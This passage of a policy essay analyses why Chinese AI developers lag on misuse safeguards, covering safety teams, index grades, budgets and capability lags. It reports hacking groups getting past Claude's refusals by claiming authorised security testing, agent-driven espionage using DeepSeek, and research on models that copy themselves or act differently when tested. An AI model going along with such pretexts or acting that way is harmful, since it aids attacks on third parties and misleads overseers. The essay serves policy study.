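ByteDance reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety in August 2026, alongside Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Its head, Wang Yinglei, previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026). The department grew out of a data team set up in 2023. Its work includes finding and cleaning training data, generating synthetic data (software-generated training material) and checking quality.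 TechNode gives no headcount and lists no tests for cyberattack or weapons skills.

Many people in ByteDance's department probably collect and clean data, so it would be a mistake to count them all as safety staff. But the department is well placed to remove dangerous virology from training data, which is a form of data cleaning and one of the few safeguards that still work after someone downloads a model. It would need biologists to decide what to remove. Whether ByteDance has hired any would be better evidence of its priorities than the department's name or size.

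A job advertisement for someone to label sensitive text is also weak evidence of work on misuse, because Chinese rules would lead any chatbot company to post one. An advertisement for a virologist or an exploit developer to test the company's own models would be much better evidence.

Other companies' arrangements are known only in outline. Alibaba divides safety work between a team at Qwen, which deals with the model, and the company's security team, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that grades AI companies on their safety practices. Z.ai has some staff or systems for responding to incidents and handling threats from models it uses internally. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, Elon Musk's well-funded American company, so a developer can have plenty of money and still spend little of it on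 safety.

How a company treats its users can also indicate how much safety staff it has. Lingua Sinica reports that OpenAI closed the China Media Project's accounts after the researchers tried just one of their prompts, while R1 and Qwen3-Max kept supplying recipes. OpenAI may have closed the accounts automatically, but someone had to build that system, decide which requests should trigger it and handle complaints. Chinese rules also require providers to act against users who break the law, so DeepSeek and Alibaba must have some staff or software for this, but they seem to use it for something other than jailbroken requests for explosives.

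Outside the companies, Chinese safety research depends mainly on universities and the state. Labenz says that China lacks American-style non-profits, in which a few people persuade a wealthy patron to fund an unpopular idea for years. In July 2026 he attended the launch of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua University in Beijing, where speakers named Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI as examples to follow. The Shanghai and Beijing city governments each set up an AI safety and governance laboratory in 2024, but a review of that year in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* found no later news of the Shanghai laboratory's work.

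### How outside experts grade the companies

The *AI Safety Index* grades nine companies, three of them Chinese. The Future of Life Institute collects evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, from published documents and a survey sent to the companies. Seven outside experts grade each company in each area against fixed standards, and the institute averages their grades. One of the seven, Yi Zeng, works in Beijing. The summer 2026 edition uses evidence up to 3 June, before Z.ai released GLM-5.2.

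Numerical scores run from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. The table leaves out two areas, governance and existential safety (plans for keeping very advanced AI under control).

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | B- | Yes |
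| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | D | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | D- | No |

The three failing companies are American, Chinese and French, and the institute reasonably concludes that inadequate safety is a global problem. However, the three highest-graded companies are all American, and no Chinese company scores above a D-.

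The scores also allow a rough check of Labenz's argument that OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the American lead. The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, a gap of 1.04 points. Without OpenAI and Anthropic, the American average falls to 1.33 and the gap to 0.59. The two companies therefore account for a little under half of the gap, less than Labenz suggests. The index covers many things besides misuse safeguards, such as whistleblower protection, so he could still be right about the safeguards themselves.

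Money doesn't explain the companies' ranking very well. Alibaba, which has its own cloud business, scored almost exactly the same as Z.ai, a start-up.

#### How much does saying little lower a grade?

The grades depend largely on what companies make public, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out. The five companies that answered the survey are the top five, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral didn't answer. Answering may raise a company's grade, or companies with more to report may be more willing to answer.

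None of the 37 indicators measures headcount or budget. Ten fall under information sharing, which directly rewards disclosure and includes an indicator for answering the survey. All three Chinese companies score at least as well in this area as they do overall, so it isn't what lowers their overall scores. Disclosure probably matters more in risk assessment, where a company that tests for dangerous capabilities but keeps the results private looks much the same as one that never tested.

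This effect has a rough limit. Suppose DeepSeek's private testing is as good as what OpenAI has shown, so that its risk assessment grade should be a low C+ (2.3) instead of an F (below 0.7). If the six areas count equally, which fits the published scores, DeepSeek's overall score would rise by 0.27 to 0.38, from 0.47 to between 0.74 and 0.85. That is a D-, still well behind Meta. DeepSeek would need hidden work in several areas to reach Meta's score, and some of the missing items, such as a published safety framework, can't be hidden.

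Reviewers rely least on a company's cooperation when grading current harms, because four of the nine indicators in that area are safety benchmarks. Z.ai and Alibaba both got a C- for current harms, ahead of Meta and xAI, but an F for risk assessment, which covers dangerous-capability tests, outside testing before release and rewards for people who report flaws.

A company that worked hard on everyday harms and hardly at all on catastrophic misuse would get this pair of grades. So would a company that tested for both but published no results, because outsiders can run benchmarks themselves but can't see private tests. The current-harms grade also depends on things that have little to do with everyday harms or catastrophic misuse, such as military use of a company's AI. Chinese law helps companies on one of the grade's indicators by requiring labels on AI-generated content.

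Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reports that in the previous edition, the reviewers praised China's binding rules on labelling and incident reporting for making Chinese companies more accountable than Western ones on some indicators. In the summer edition, the reviewers say that Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek have not published safety frameworks and that their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than their own leadership. Several Chinese companies had promised such frameworks at the 2024 Seoul summit. The reviewers call complete deference to government guidance "complete passivity".

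If a company's rating largely reflects the law, it is a poor measure of how much safety work the company would do by choice. In that case, each rating would be below a D- without the law's contribution. Z.ai is a partial exception, since the institute describes it as more open than its Chinese peers and credits it with building some safety research into its products.

### Fifty papers a month

Chinese researchers publish far more on AI safety than these grades might suggest. Concordia AI's database of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety, meaning the dangers of the most capable models, shows a couple of papers a month in 2023. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) gives an average of nearly 15 a month for the six months before May 2024. By mid-2026 the average was 50 to 60 a month. Labenz puts the monthly figure for the United States and other English-speaking countries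 at anywhere from 50 to a few hundred.

Most of this growth happened outside the companies. Concordia's 2024 report identified 11 research groups that wrote a substantial portion of the papers, and Labenz found that the work is done mainly in universities. The people he met were professors with ordinary academic careers. He asked one who had published extensively on AI safety whether colleagues compared their estimates of the chance of catastrophe over lunch. The professor said no and wondered whether Americans really did.

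The number of papers on frontier safety is growing, but work on misuse may not be growing as fast. Labenz picked out papers on models that copy themselves, models that behave differently when they detect a test, and robots that attackers can confuse with altered images. These papers closely follow Western research by groups such as Apollo Research and Palisade Research. They are mostly about what a model might do on its own, and would do little to stop a person from using GLM-5.3 against a hospital. However, Concordia's 2024 report does mention Chinese work on misuse in biology and chemistry and on unlearning.

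State-backed laboratories can also test for dangerous capabilities. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a roughly 100-page assessment of about 20 Chinese and Western models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI that the findings resembled those of Western laboratories and that China cares about the same safety risks.

Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26* objects that a substantial part of the CAC's tests for Chinese models measures agreement with the Communist Party's idea of safety. That is true, but the Shanghai assessment is separate research, and the political content of the CAC's tests doesn't make it less serious. The objection is stronger against Clark's conclusion about China as a whole. A state laboratory's report shows that Chinese scientists care about these risks and know how to measure them, but the tests a company must pass before launch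 are better evidence of what its managers will spend money on.

### Does the research reach the products?

DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not resist attacks that researchers had already described in public, which suggests that university research is not reaching the companies. Blocking an old jailbreak requires no new science, so more Chinese papers would probably not have helped.

Z.ai, which grew out of Tsinghua University, is a better case. Its GLM-5.2 withstood all 31 public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried. That resistance may come partly from the company's academic connections, but it could equally come from Western papers or from the company's own engineers, who have customers to satisfy. CAISI's results can't show which.

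Chinese companies don't depend on Chinese universities for this knowledge, because most of the relevant research is public and in English. Labenz says that one large Chinese technology company runs an AI agent that reads the American debate on AI safety every day and writes a report on it. This suggests that someone there is interested, but reading the debate costs far less than hiring a team to attack the company's models before every release.

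The universities may matter more as a source of staff. A country that produces 50 to 60 papers a month on frontier safety probably has hundreds of researchers with relevant training, so a Chinese company could build a team much more easily in 2026 than in 2023. Work on misuse also needs people who know virology or software exploits. Machine-learning departments don't train them, but China has plenty of both. A general shortage of qualified people is therefore not a very convincing explanation for Alibaba, though a start-up might not be able to match its salaries.

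One Chinese idea would be especially useful to companies that release weights. At an event around the World AI Conference in July 2026, Labenz saw a presentation on isolating dangerous skills in a "mixture of experts", a model made of many parts (the experts), only some of which work on any given piece of text. If training could concentrate dangerous knowledge in a few experts, a developer could delete them before publishing the weights. The presenters claimed on a slide that users could switch off or remove the harmful experts. The podcast's staff searched in English and Chinese and found no paper, so outsiders can't yet check how well the method works or how easily an attacker could retrain the model in the deleted skills. American researchers working with Anthropic have published a similar idea.

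## Does following the frontier on a smaller budget explain the gap?

China has researchers who could staff safety teams, but a company still has to pay them and give them computing time it could have used for its next model. People who blame the weak safeguards on Chinese companies trailing the leaders often have this trade-off in mind. They may also mean that a model several months behind adds little danger because attackers can already get the same help elsewhere.

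A company that lacks money would probably build better safeguards if it had more, because its *I* is small in *E*(*h*) = *I* × *s*(*h*). A company that thinks its model adds no danger has little reason to build safeguards at any budget, so its *s*(*h*) is small. The added-danger argument is therefore about priorities, even though it starts from the company being behind the frontier.

### What can a Chinese start-up afford?

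Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* cites press reports that DeepSeek's annualised revenue was approaching $500 million in July 2026 and that Z.ai was on track to become the first Chinese AI company with $1 billion in annual revenue. American companies spend far more. Transformer puts the projected cost of Meta's data-centre project in Louisiana at up to $250 billion, more than three times the $71 billion valuation DeepSeek was seeking from investors.

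Chinese developers also earn little from chatbots at home. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese customers pay for video generation but hardly at all for text, so growth has to come from abroad. DeepSeek competes in foreign markets on price. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Running a filter on every conversation would reduce that price advantage.

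Chips are also scarce. Practitioners told Graylin that Huawei's AI chips are roughly two generations behind the best foreign ones. Developers therefore still train their leading models mostly on Nvidia hardware that they access through partners abroad, and their engineers lose time adapting models to domestic chips. Several people told him that American restrictions leave less computing power for safety testing. They had an interest in saying so because they wanted the restrictions lifted, but the claim is probably true to some extent.

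Some safety work also costs about the same whatever the model cost to build, so it adds proportionally more to a follower's spending. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader spends $1 billion reaching some level of capability and another $50 million on safeguards, which adds 5%. If a follower reaches the same level for $100 million, the same safeguards add 50%.

However, some of the missing work would cost little even by a start-up's standards. In the week that Transformer reported those revenues, Anthropic advertised 32 jobs on catastrophic threats, including analysts for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. If each employee cost $300,000 a year, all 32 would cost $9.6 million, about 2% of DeepSeek's revenue and 1% of Z.ai's. A Chinese company could probably hire similar staff for less.

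Most of the cost of a test is in designing it, and running it takes little computing power. The Decoder reports that in the joint British and American test of Kimi K3, the simulated attack on a corporate network had a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. Ten attempts would use at most a billion tokens, which would cost $1,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million.

Delaying a release may hurt a start-up more than either. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August, and Kimi K3 took the lead among open models in between. According to The Straits Times, Z.ai still delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for extra safety testing, which is about a quarter of the time between the two versions.

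A tight budget is a believable reason for lacking a large team that finds and fixes new jailbreaks every week, but a much less believable one for leaving an old public jailbreak working on an API or employing no biologist. Graylin also found that Chinese labs generally treat safety as complying with government rules. If that is right, a company with twice as many chips might well use them all to train a better model.

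### Do richer companies do better?

If money is the main problem, Alibaba, Tencent and Ant should have better safeguards than the start-ups, because they have profitable businesses outside AI. Labenz did find large companies more inclined to safety work, but he suggests on Cognitive Revolution that this may be because older companies have more mature habits. He adds that a company that moves customers' money has to be careful about an AI agent getting out of control. Ant's caution may therefore do much more to protect its own payments than to protect strangers from hackers.

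Alibaba's index grade and Qwen3-Max's recipes for explosives suggest that following the frontier on a smaller budget does not explain the gap. Tencent and Ant are harder to judge because outside testers have concentrated on the start-ups.

Companies with both large and small budgets also acted in the autumn of 2026. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba, Tencent and the much smaller Moonshot all released models with reduced offensive cyber abilities within a short period. Whatever prompted the releases, a start-up of Moonshot's size could afford to make this change.

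Western companies behind the leaders are a useful comparison because they don't answer to Chinese regulators. Elon Musk's xAI is the clearest case. It had enough money to build Colossus 2, a data centre in Tennessee, yet it got an F in the AI Safety Index, and Gleave ranks its Grok models well below the leaders' at resisting jailbreaks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, says xAI also rewrote its safety framework to drop commitments on whistleblower protection and disclosure of training data.

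France's Mistral is a better match for DeepSeek, since it is smaller and publishes weights. It came last in the index, which is consistent with the budget explanation. But its ranking isn't strong support, because the index rewards disclosure and Labenz did not discuss how Mistral's models resist jailbreaks.

BioTIER, a benchmark from the American non-profit SecureBio, covers more of the field by comparing how 52 models refuse dangerous biology requests. Transformer reports that refusals varied hugely and that a small number of highly capable closed models had the strongest protection. Weak protection on biology therefore seems normal outside a small group of leaders.

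The companies behind the leaders vary enormously in wealth, from Alibaba and xAI to Mistral, but all have index grades of D- or F except Meta, which has a D+. Being behind seems to predict weak safeguards better than having less money does, but it may not be the cause. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic worried about catastrophic risks from the start, which could explain their companies' safeguards as well as their position at the front could. However, Musk has also worried publicly about these risks for years, and xAI got an F.

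### How far behind are Chinese models?

Testers measure a lag by finding the earlier American model that scores about the same as a new Chinese one, then counting the months between their releases.

| Test | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro, via Digital Watch | Overall capability | About 8 months |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | Overall capability | About 6 months, level with GPT-5.2 |
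| UK AISI on GLM-5.2 | Long simulated network attacks | About 7 months, level with Opus 4.5 |
| UK AISI on GLM-5.2 | Narrow cyber tasks | About 4 months, level with Opus 4.6 |
| NIST on GLM-5.3, via The Straits Times | Cyber capability | About 4 months |

David Sacks, the White House's former AI lead, gave a similar figure of six to nine months in June 2026, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. The lag on cyber tasks is getting shorter. UK AISI put it at six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and at four to seven months for GLM-5.2.

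How far a model lags in one skill is a poor guide to how far it lags in another. Moonshot described Kimi K3 as close to the frontier in general ability, but it scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. GLM-5.3 did much better at building exploits only a month later. None of the lags in the table measures how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon, where a wrong guess would be worst.

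The figures also cover only released models. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that Chinese developers could have much better models that nobody outside has seen. American developers could too, and Anthropic has announced one, Mythos Preview, without putting it on general sale.

### Does a late model add danger?

Labenz compares the Chinese start-ups to Meta, which published Llama 2 and Llama 3 on the theory that any disaster models that capable could cause would already have happened. Labenz, who briefly worked for Meta testing one of its models, adds that people had found jailbreaks for the leaders' models, so determined users could already see what those models would do without safeguards. He thinks Meta has so far been proved right. This is his reading of Meta, and he cites no Chinese company making the same argument.

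Writing in Transformer in July 2026, Shakeel Hashim applied similar reasoning to Kimi K3. He wrote that the model probably lacked dangerous cyber abilities, and that publishing its weights therefore carried few risks and large benefits for China. He expected Chinese models to become dangerous, "likely in the next six months". Z.ai released GLM-5.3 the following month, and in Anthropic's tests it built exploits nearly as often as Mythos Preview did.

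The reasoning about Llama doesn't fit GLM-5.3 well. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview only about four months earlier and had never offered it to the public. Fasano and colleagues explain that Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start, and that the organisations it gave access to used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In August, ordinary criminals who couldn't buy that ability from Anthropic could download something close to it. Z.ai gave vetted security partners two weeks with GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

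Fasano and colleagues work for a company that gains from this argument, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting them. A lag is the number of months since a capability first existed, while the added danger depends on when attackers could first use it freely. If the leading developers protect a capability with good safeguards, the first unguarded model to reach that level adds most of the danger, however late it arrives.

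#### A weaker model can be the better tool

A safeguard that rarely catches any single step could still stop most long attacks. In the simulated corporate network, the strongest American models, with their filters off, completed all 32 steps in six or seven of ten attempts, while Kimi K3 did so in one of ten. Suppose the American company turns its filter on, the filter catches each step only 5% of the time, and one catch ends the attack because the company closes the account. The chance of getting through 32 steps uncaught is then 0.95^32, or about 19%. Multiplying this by a 65% success rate gives about 13%, slightly above Kimi K3's 10%. If the filter catches 10% of steps, the American model's success rate falls to about 2%.

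These numbers overstate how well the safeguards work. Attackers can open new accounts, and a filter that misses one disguised request will often miss the next one too. Hackers do get past American safeguards. CrowdStrike examined four groups that ran attacks between May and August 2026, including break-ins at healthcare organisations in Argentina. The groups mostly used versions of Claude, along with DeepSeek models, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which relays a WIRED report. All four got around the models' safeguards, often by claiming that the work was authorised security testing.

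The four groups' success with Claude is the best evidence for the view that a Chinese model adds little. If hackers can talk Claude into helping, a free model with weak refusals saves them some trouble but doesn't give them a new ability. But Mythos Preview wasn't on general sale, so the groups probably used weaker versions of Claude, and their success is weak evidence of what GLM-5.3 adds.

At least one case points in the other direction. The OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that a Chinese-speaking hacker used DeepSeek to scan and break into systems automatically after Western AI services refused the offensive tasks. The OECD's entry is an AI-generated summary, so it deserves less weight than CrowdStrike's analysis. If it is accurate, the Western services refused as intended, but the attacker still got help from an unguarded alternative.

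### What CrowdStrike found in 14 countries

In October 2026, CrowdStrike reported a much larger campaign by a group it calls Vapor Panda and links to China. The group used ARTEX, an open-source program that gives a language model hacking tools and divides an intrusion among several agents. CrowdStrike saw a single ARTEX controller attack organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days from 17 October. The attackers had left the controller partly exposed, so CrowdStrike could recover the agents' transcripts.

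The group targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, American defence and semiconductor companies, and telecoms providers. CrowdStrike told the news site CyberScoop that the group had compromised about 140 of them, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). That figure includes cases where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence. For nine organisations, CrowdStrike confirmed what the attackers did after getting in. The agents could issue more than 1,500 commands an hour, compared with up to 40 for a person at a keyboard.

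DeepSeek's model did most of the work in Vapor Panda's campaign, so CrowdStrike's finding is good evidence that people use Chinese models for serious attacks. It is much weaker evidence about safeguards. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) also mentions a second commercial model that the company could not identify. The documentation for the ARTEX hacking framework suggests that it can connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI too, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. Vapor Panda might have done nearly as well with one of those models. A human operator also gave instructions in Mandarin throughout, and the group had been attacking governments since 2021, long before it used AI agents.

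The attackers may have picked DeepSeek for its price. The planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens during one intrusion. That would cost $700 at an assumed 50 cents per million tokens and $7,000 at an assumed $5. The group was attacking many organisations at once. Weak refusals would have helped too, but CrowdStrike's results can't show which mattered more.

It is also unclear whether the group used DeepSeek's own service or a copy running elsewhere. If it used DeepSeek's service, the company could have noticed an account sending over a billion tokens about stealing administrators' passwords, and the published weights played no part in the misuse. Account monitoring couldn't have helped if the group used a private copy.

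Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) notes that the reports cite no confirmation from a government or a victim. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks. The Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 reports a similar trend, saying that state-linked Chinese groups more than doubled their attacks after adopting AI. Its researchers couldn't always tell which model the attackers had used, according to OODA Loop's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say*.

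### Can a copy leave the safeguards behind?

A follower can also save money through distillation, which means training its model on the leading models' answers. eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* notes that an April 2026 White House memo accused foreign entities, mainly based in China, of doing this to American models on an industrial scale. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, later accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. The US government is competing with China, and it hasn't published evidence that would let outsiders check these accusations.

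If the accusations are right, safeguards would easily get lost in the copying. The copier sends the American model many useful questions, mostly about programming and long tasks, and trains its own model on the answers. Those answers don't include the American company's filters or account monitoring. They include refusals only if the copier asks for something harmful, and it can delete those before training. The new model learns how to work through a long programming job, which is also most of what it needs for a long hacking job, but it learns almost nothing about when to refuse.

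No published experiment seems to have tested this on dangerous requests. In the closest one, by CTGT, DeepSeek's political censorship did not carry over to a model trained on its answers.

Copying could also have the opposite effect, because a model can learn to refuse plainly harmful requests from refusals left in the copied data. It probably wouldn't learn the original model's resistance to jailbreaks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fits this pattern, but that doesn't show that copying occurred, because cheap refusal training by DeepSeek itself would have the same result.

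The Decoder offers another kind of evidence. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking questions, so Claude's answers would contain little about building exploits. A model trained on those answers should be strong in general but weak at hacking, which describes Kimi K3 fairly well. If that is why Kimi K3 is weak at hacking, the filters on American services also keep some dangerous skills out of models trained on their answers.

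GLM models fit this explanation less well. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, a blog post and a weak source, says that GLM 5.1, allegedly a copy of Opus 4.6, beat Opus 4.6 at finding and exploiting real flaws in a private test. GLM-5.3 is a stronger counterexample. It nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, even though the public had no access to Mythos Preview's answers. Z.ai could have copied general programming skill from other American models, but it probably developed much of the hacking ability itself. If so, copying doesn't explain GLM-5.3's weak safeguards, and Z.ai had its own test scores to show how capable the model was before it published the weights.

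## Do Chinese developers and officials see less danger in catastrophic misuse?

Z.ai could measure GLM-5.3's hacking ability, and it held the model back for two weeks before releasing it to everyone. Its managers may have thought the remaining danger was small, or that judging it was the government's job. Public statements by Chinese companies, officials and scientists give some idea of which view is more common.

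Those statements cover two different dangers. Misuse means a person uses a model to attack a network or make a weapon. Loss of control means an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it. Work on one does little to prevent the other, since a model that never deceives its developer may still write ransomware for a customer. Many of the quotations people cite to show Chinese concern about catastrophe are about loss of control, so they are weak evidence about misuse safeguards.

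### What the companies have signed

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, they promised not to develop or deploy models whose risks they couldn't sufficiently reduce. Singer (2025) explains in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that each company was meant to set red lines, meaning capabilities it considered too dangerous, and plan what to do if a model crossed them.

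Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, counts Zhipu, now Z.ai, as the only Chinese developer that signed at the summit. The organisers had approached others, and he doesn't think their absence necessarily meant they weren't interested. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers mention several Chinese signatories, so others may have signed later. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had still not published safety frameworks in June 2026, two years after the summit.

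Seventeen Chinese companies signed a domestic pledge in December 2024, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). They included DeepSeek, Z.ai, MiniMax, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance's subsidiary Volcano Engine, but not Moonshot. The companies made six promises:

- to name a leader responsible for AI safety and set up specialised teams;
- to have experts attack their models before each release or update;
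- to protect training data and users' data;
- to secure the computers and software that run their models;
- to tell the public about their models' abilities, limits and risks;
- to research the risks of new applications such as agents and robots.

The text doesn't mention weapons or cyberattacks. The testing promise prioritizes a model's general reasoning and its performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A company could keep all six promises without testing whether its model would help someone make a nerve agent.

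The pledge also has no red lines, which were the core of the Seoul commitments. Singer suggests that red lines might have looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show that it was embracing AI, after a crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic. If he is right, the omission reflects a wish for economic growth more than disbelief in the danger. The pledge includes a line on taking "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives", which is relevant to companies that publish weights, but it doesn't define "appropriate".

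CAICT helped update the pledge in July 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that the sixth promise now covers assessing the abuse of AI systems "in high-risk scenarios". This is much closer to a promise about misuse, though the scenarios aren't specified. CAICT also published 43 examples of how companies carry out the promises, but they are too generic to show what any one company does.

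### What company leaders talk about

Individual company leaders have said less about misuse. In the interviews that Western analysts cite, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot and Joe Tsai of Alibaba don't mention it among their reasons for or against open release. According to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*, a public discussion among the heads of AI teams at Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu covered topics including technical trends and competition with the United States.

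A report by Tencent's research institute on the security and ethics of large models highlighted a well-known list of ten vulnerabilities in language-model software, according to ChinAI. That list mostly covers protecting a company's own systems and customers from attackers. Like Z.ai's work on hijacking, it does less to protect other people from attacks by those customers.

Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the start-up StepFun, went further than most by signing the Shanghai Consensus in July 2025 with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other well-known scientists. They mainly warned that future AI systems may deceive people and escape their control, and called for red lines on the systems' behaviour.

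Alvin Graylin got a similar impression from private conversations in July 2026. Graylin and colleagues report that attention to chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive misuse was "comparatively thin" and that loss of control was largely absent from the labs' priorities. The labs he visited defined AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treated it as one long-term goal among several. That definition sounds less alarming than superintelligence, but it still covers skills that could be misused, such as virology and breaking into networks.

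Chinese executives' silence about misuse is only weak evidence of what they believe. An American company that sells closed models can use warnings about misuse to argue for rules that suit it, but a Chinese executive who said his free model might help terrorists would mostly frighten foreign customers and draw his regulator's attention. The leaders of one large technology company did tell Nathan Labenz in private that they care about CBRN risks.

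### What officials have said

Chinese officials have spoken about both dangers, usually in general terms. The table lists the main statements.

| Date | Speaker | On misuse | On loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Communist Party leadership meeting | Groups AI safety with cybersecurity and biological security; names no AI misuse | Not named |
| July 2025 | Yu Xiaohui, head of CAICT | Warns of CBRN misuse | No warning reported |
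| November 2025 | CAICT report | Rates hacking help from coding models as a high risk; omits CBRN | Medium-to-low priority |
| November 2025 | Central government's arms-control white paper | Names AI and chemicals only | Wants people to control weapon systems |
| July 2026 | President Xi Jinping | "Abuses and malicious use", with no examples | "Forestall loss of control" |
| September 2026 | Cyberspace Administration of China | Biological risks | Flags the risk |

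The 2024 meeting made oversight of AI safety a national priority, according to Concordia AI's *2024 in Review*. The official study materials, which Xi co-edited, call for forward-looking prevention, according to *AI Policy in China*, a talk that FAR.AI published. Neither defines the risks.

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent malicious use and keep AI under human control (Xi 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI*). In DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes that this was his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. His remarks on misuse were much vaguer. The official summary, Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), included human control but omitted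 malicious use, though the omission may reflect the summary's length.

Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group writes in the same forum that when Chinese models lagged, decision makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and thought rules on applications were enough. Now that the models are near the frontier, officials talk about safety more. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a broader pattern like this, in which policy shifts between control and growth as China's view of its own technology and economy changes. If Lu's explanation is right, part of the difference in outlook comes from China having been behind, and that part should shrink as the gap does.

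Chinese researchers also had some evidence to support a relaxed view of hacking. In late 2025 a team from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences tested seven frontier models on realistic attacks. None got past real defences such as web application firewalls, and the team concluded that the models did not yet pose a significant threat in real-world attacks. That conclusion was reasonable given the results, but by August 2026 anyone could download GLM-5.3.

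The central government's arms-control white paper, published on 27 November 2025, describes risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals (those with both civilian and weapons uses) as "increasingly prominent". Its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues don't mention risks from AI. AI Safety in China cautions that the government may have mentioned the chemical risks simply to advertise a workshop it had co-hosted with the international chemical weapons watchdog, and that Chinese government bodies have mentioned AI-related biological and nuclear risks elsewhere. The omission therefore doesn't show that officials dismiss the other dangers.

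#### How CAICT ranks the dangers

CAICT gave a clearer account of its priorities three days before the white paper. The account ranks risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is and how mature the technology is. According to ChinAI, some of the people who wrote it work with the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, so the ranking probably reflects more than one institute's opinion. It puts loss of control at medium-to-low priority because it is very severe but unlikely in the near term. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries rank higher, at medium priority, because they are less severe but likely.

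This ranking doesn't necessarily mean that CAICT thinks loss of control is less likely than Western experts do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official scores severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. A data leak with a severity of 2 and a likelihood of 5 scores 10, while loss of control, with a severity of 5 and a likelihood of 1, scores 5. Now suppose the official estimates the damage in money instead. If data leaks cost $1 billion a year and loss of control has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of doing $100 trillion of damage, the expected cost of loss of control is $100 billion a year, 100 times that of the leaks. The rankings differ because the five-point scale counts the worst catastrophe as only two and a half times as bad as a leak. Two people could therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about priorities because they score the risks differently. CAICT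 may not use a scale like this, but any method that gives heavy weight to present likelihood will have a similar effect.

A biological attack, like loss of control, would be very severe but is unlikely in any given year. CAICT's report omits CBRN, which is surprising because Yu had warned about it four months earlier. Hacking ranks high because it is already happening. The report mentions KawaiiGPT, a black-market tool that people could install from a public code-sharing site in under five minutes, though ChinAI cites another analysis that found such tools technically underwhelming.

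If developers think as CAICT does, their models should have stronger safeguards against cyberattacks than against biological misuse. GLM-5.2 fits this because its safeguards were weaker on biology, but it is only one model.

### The experts and their network

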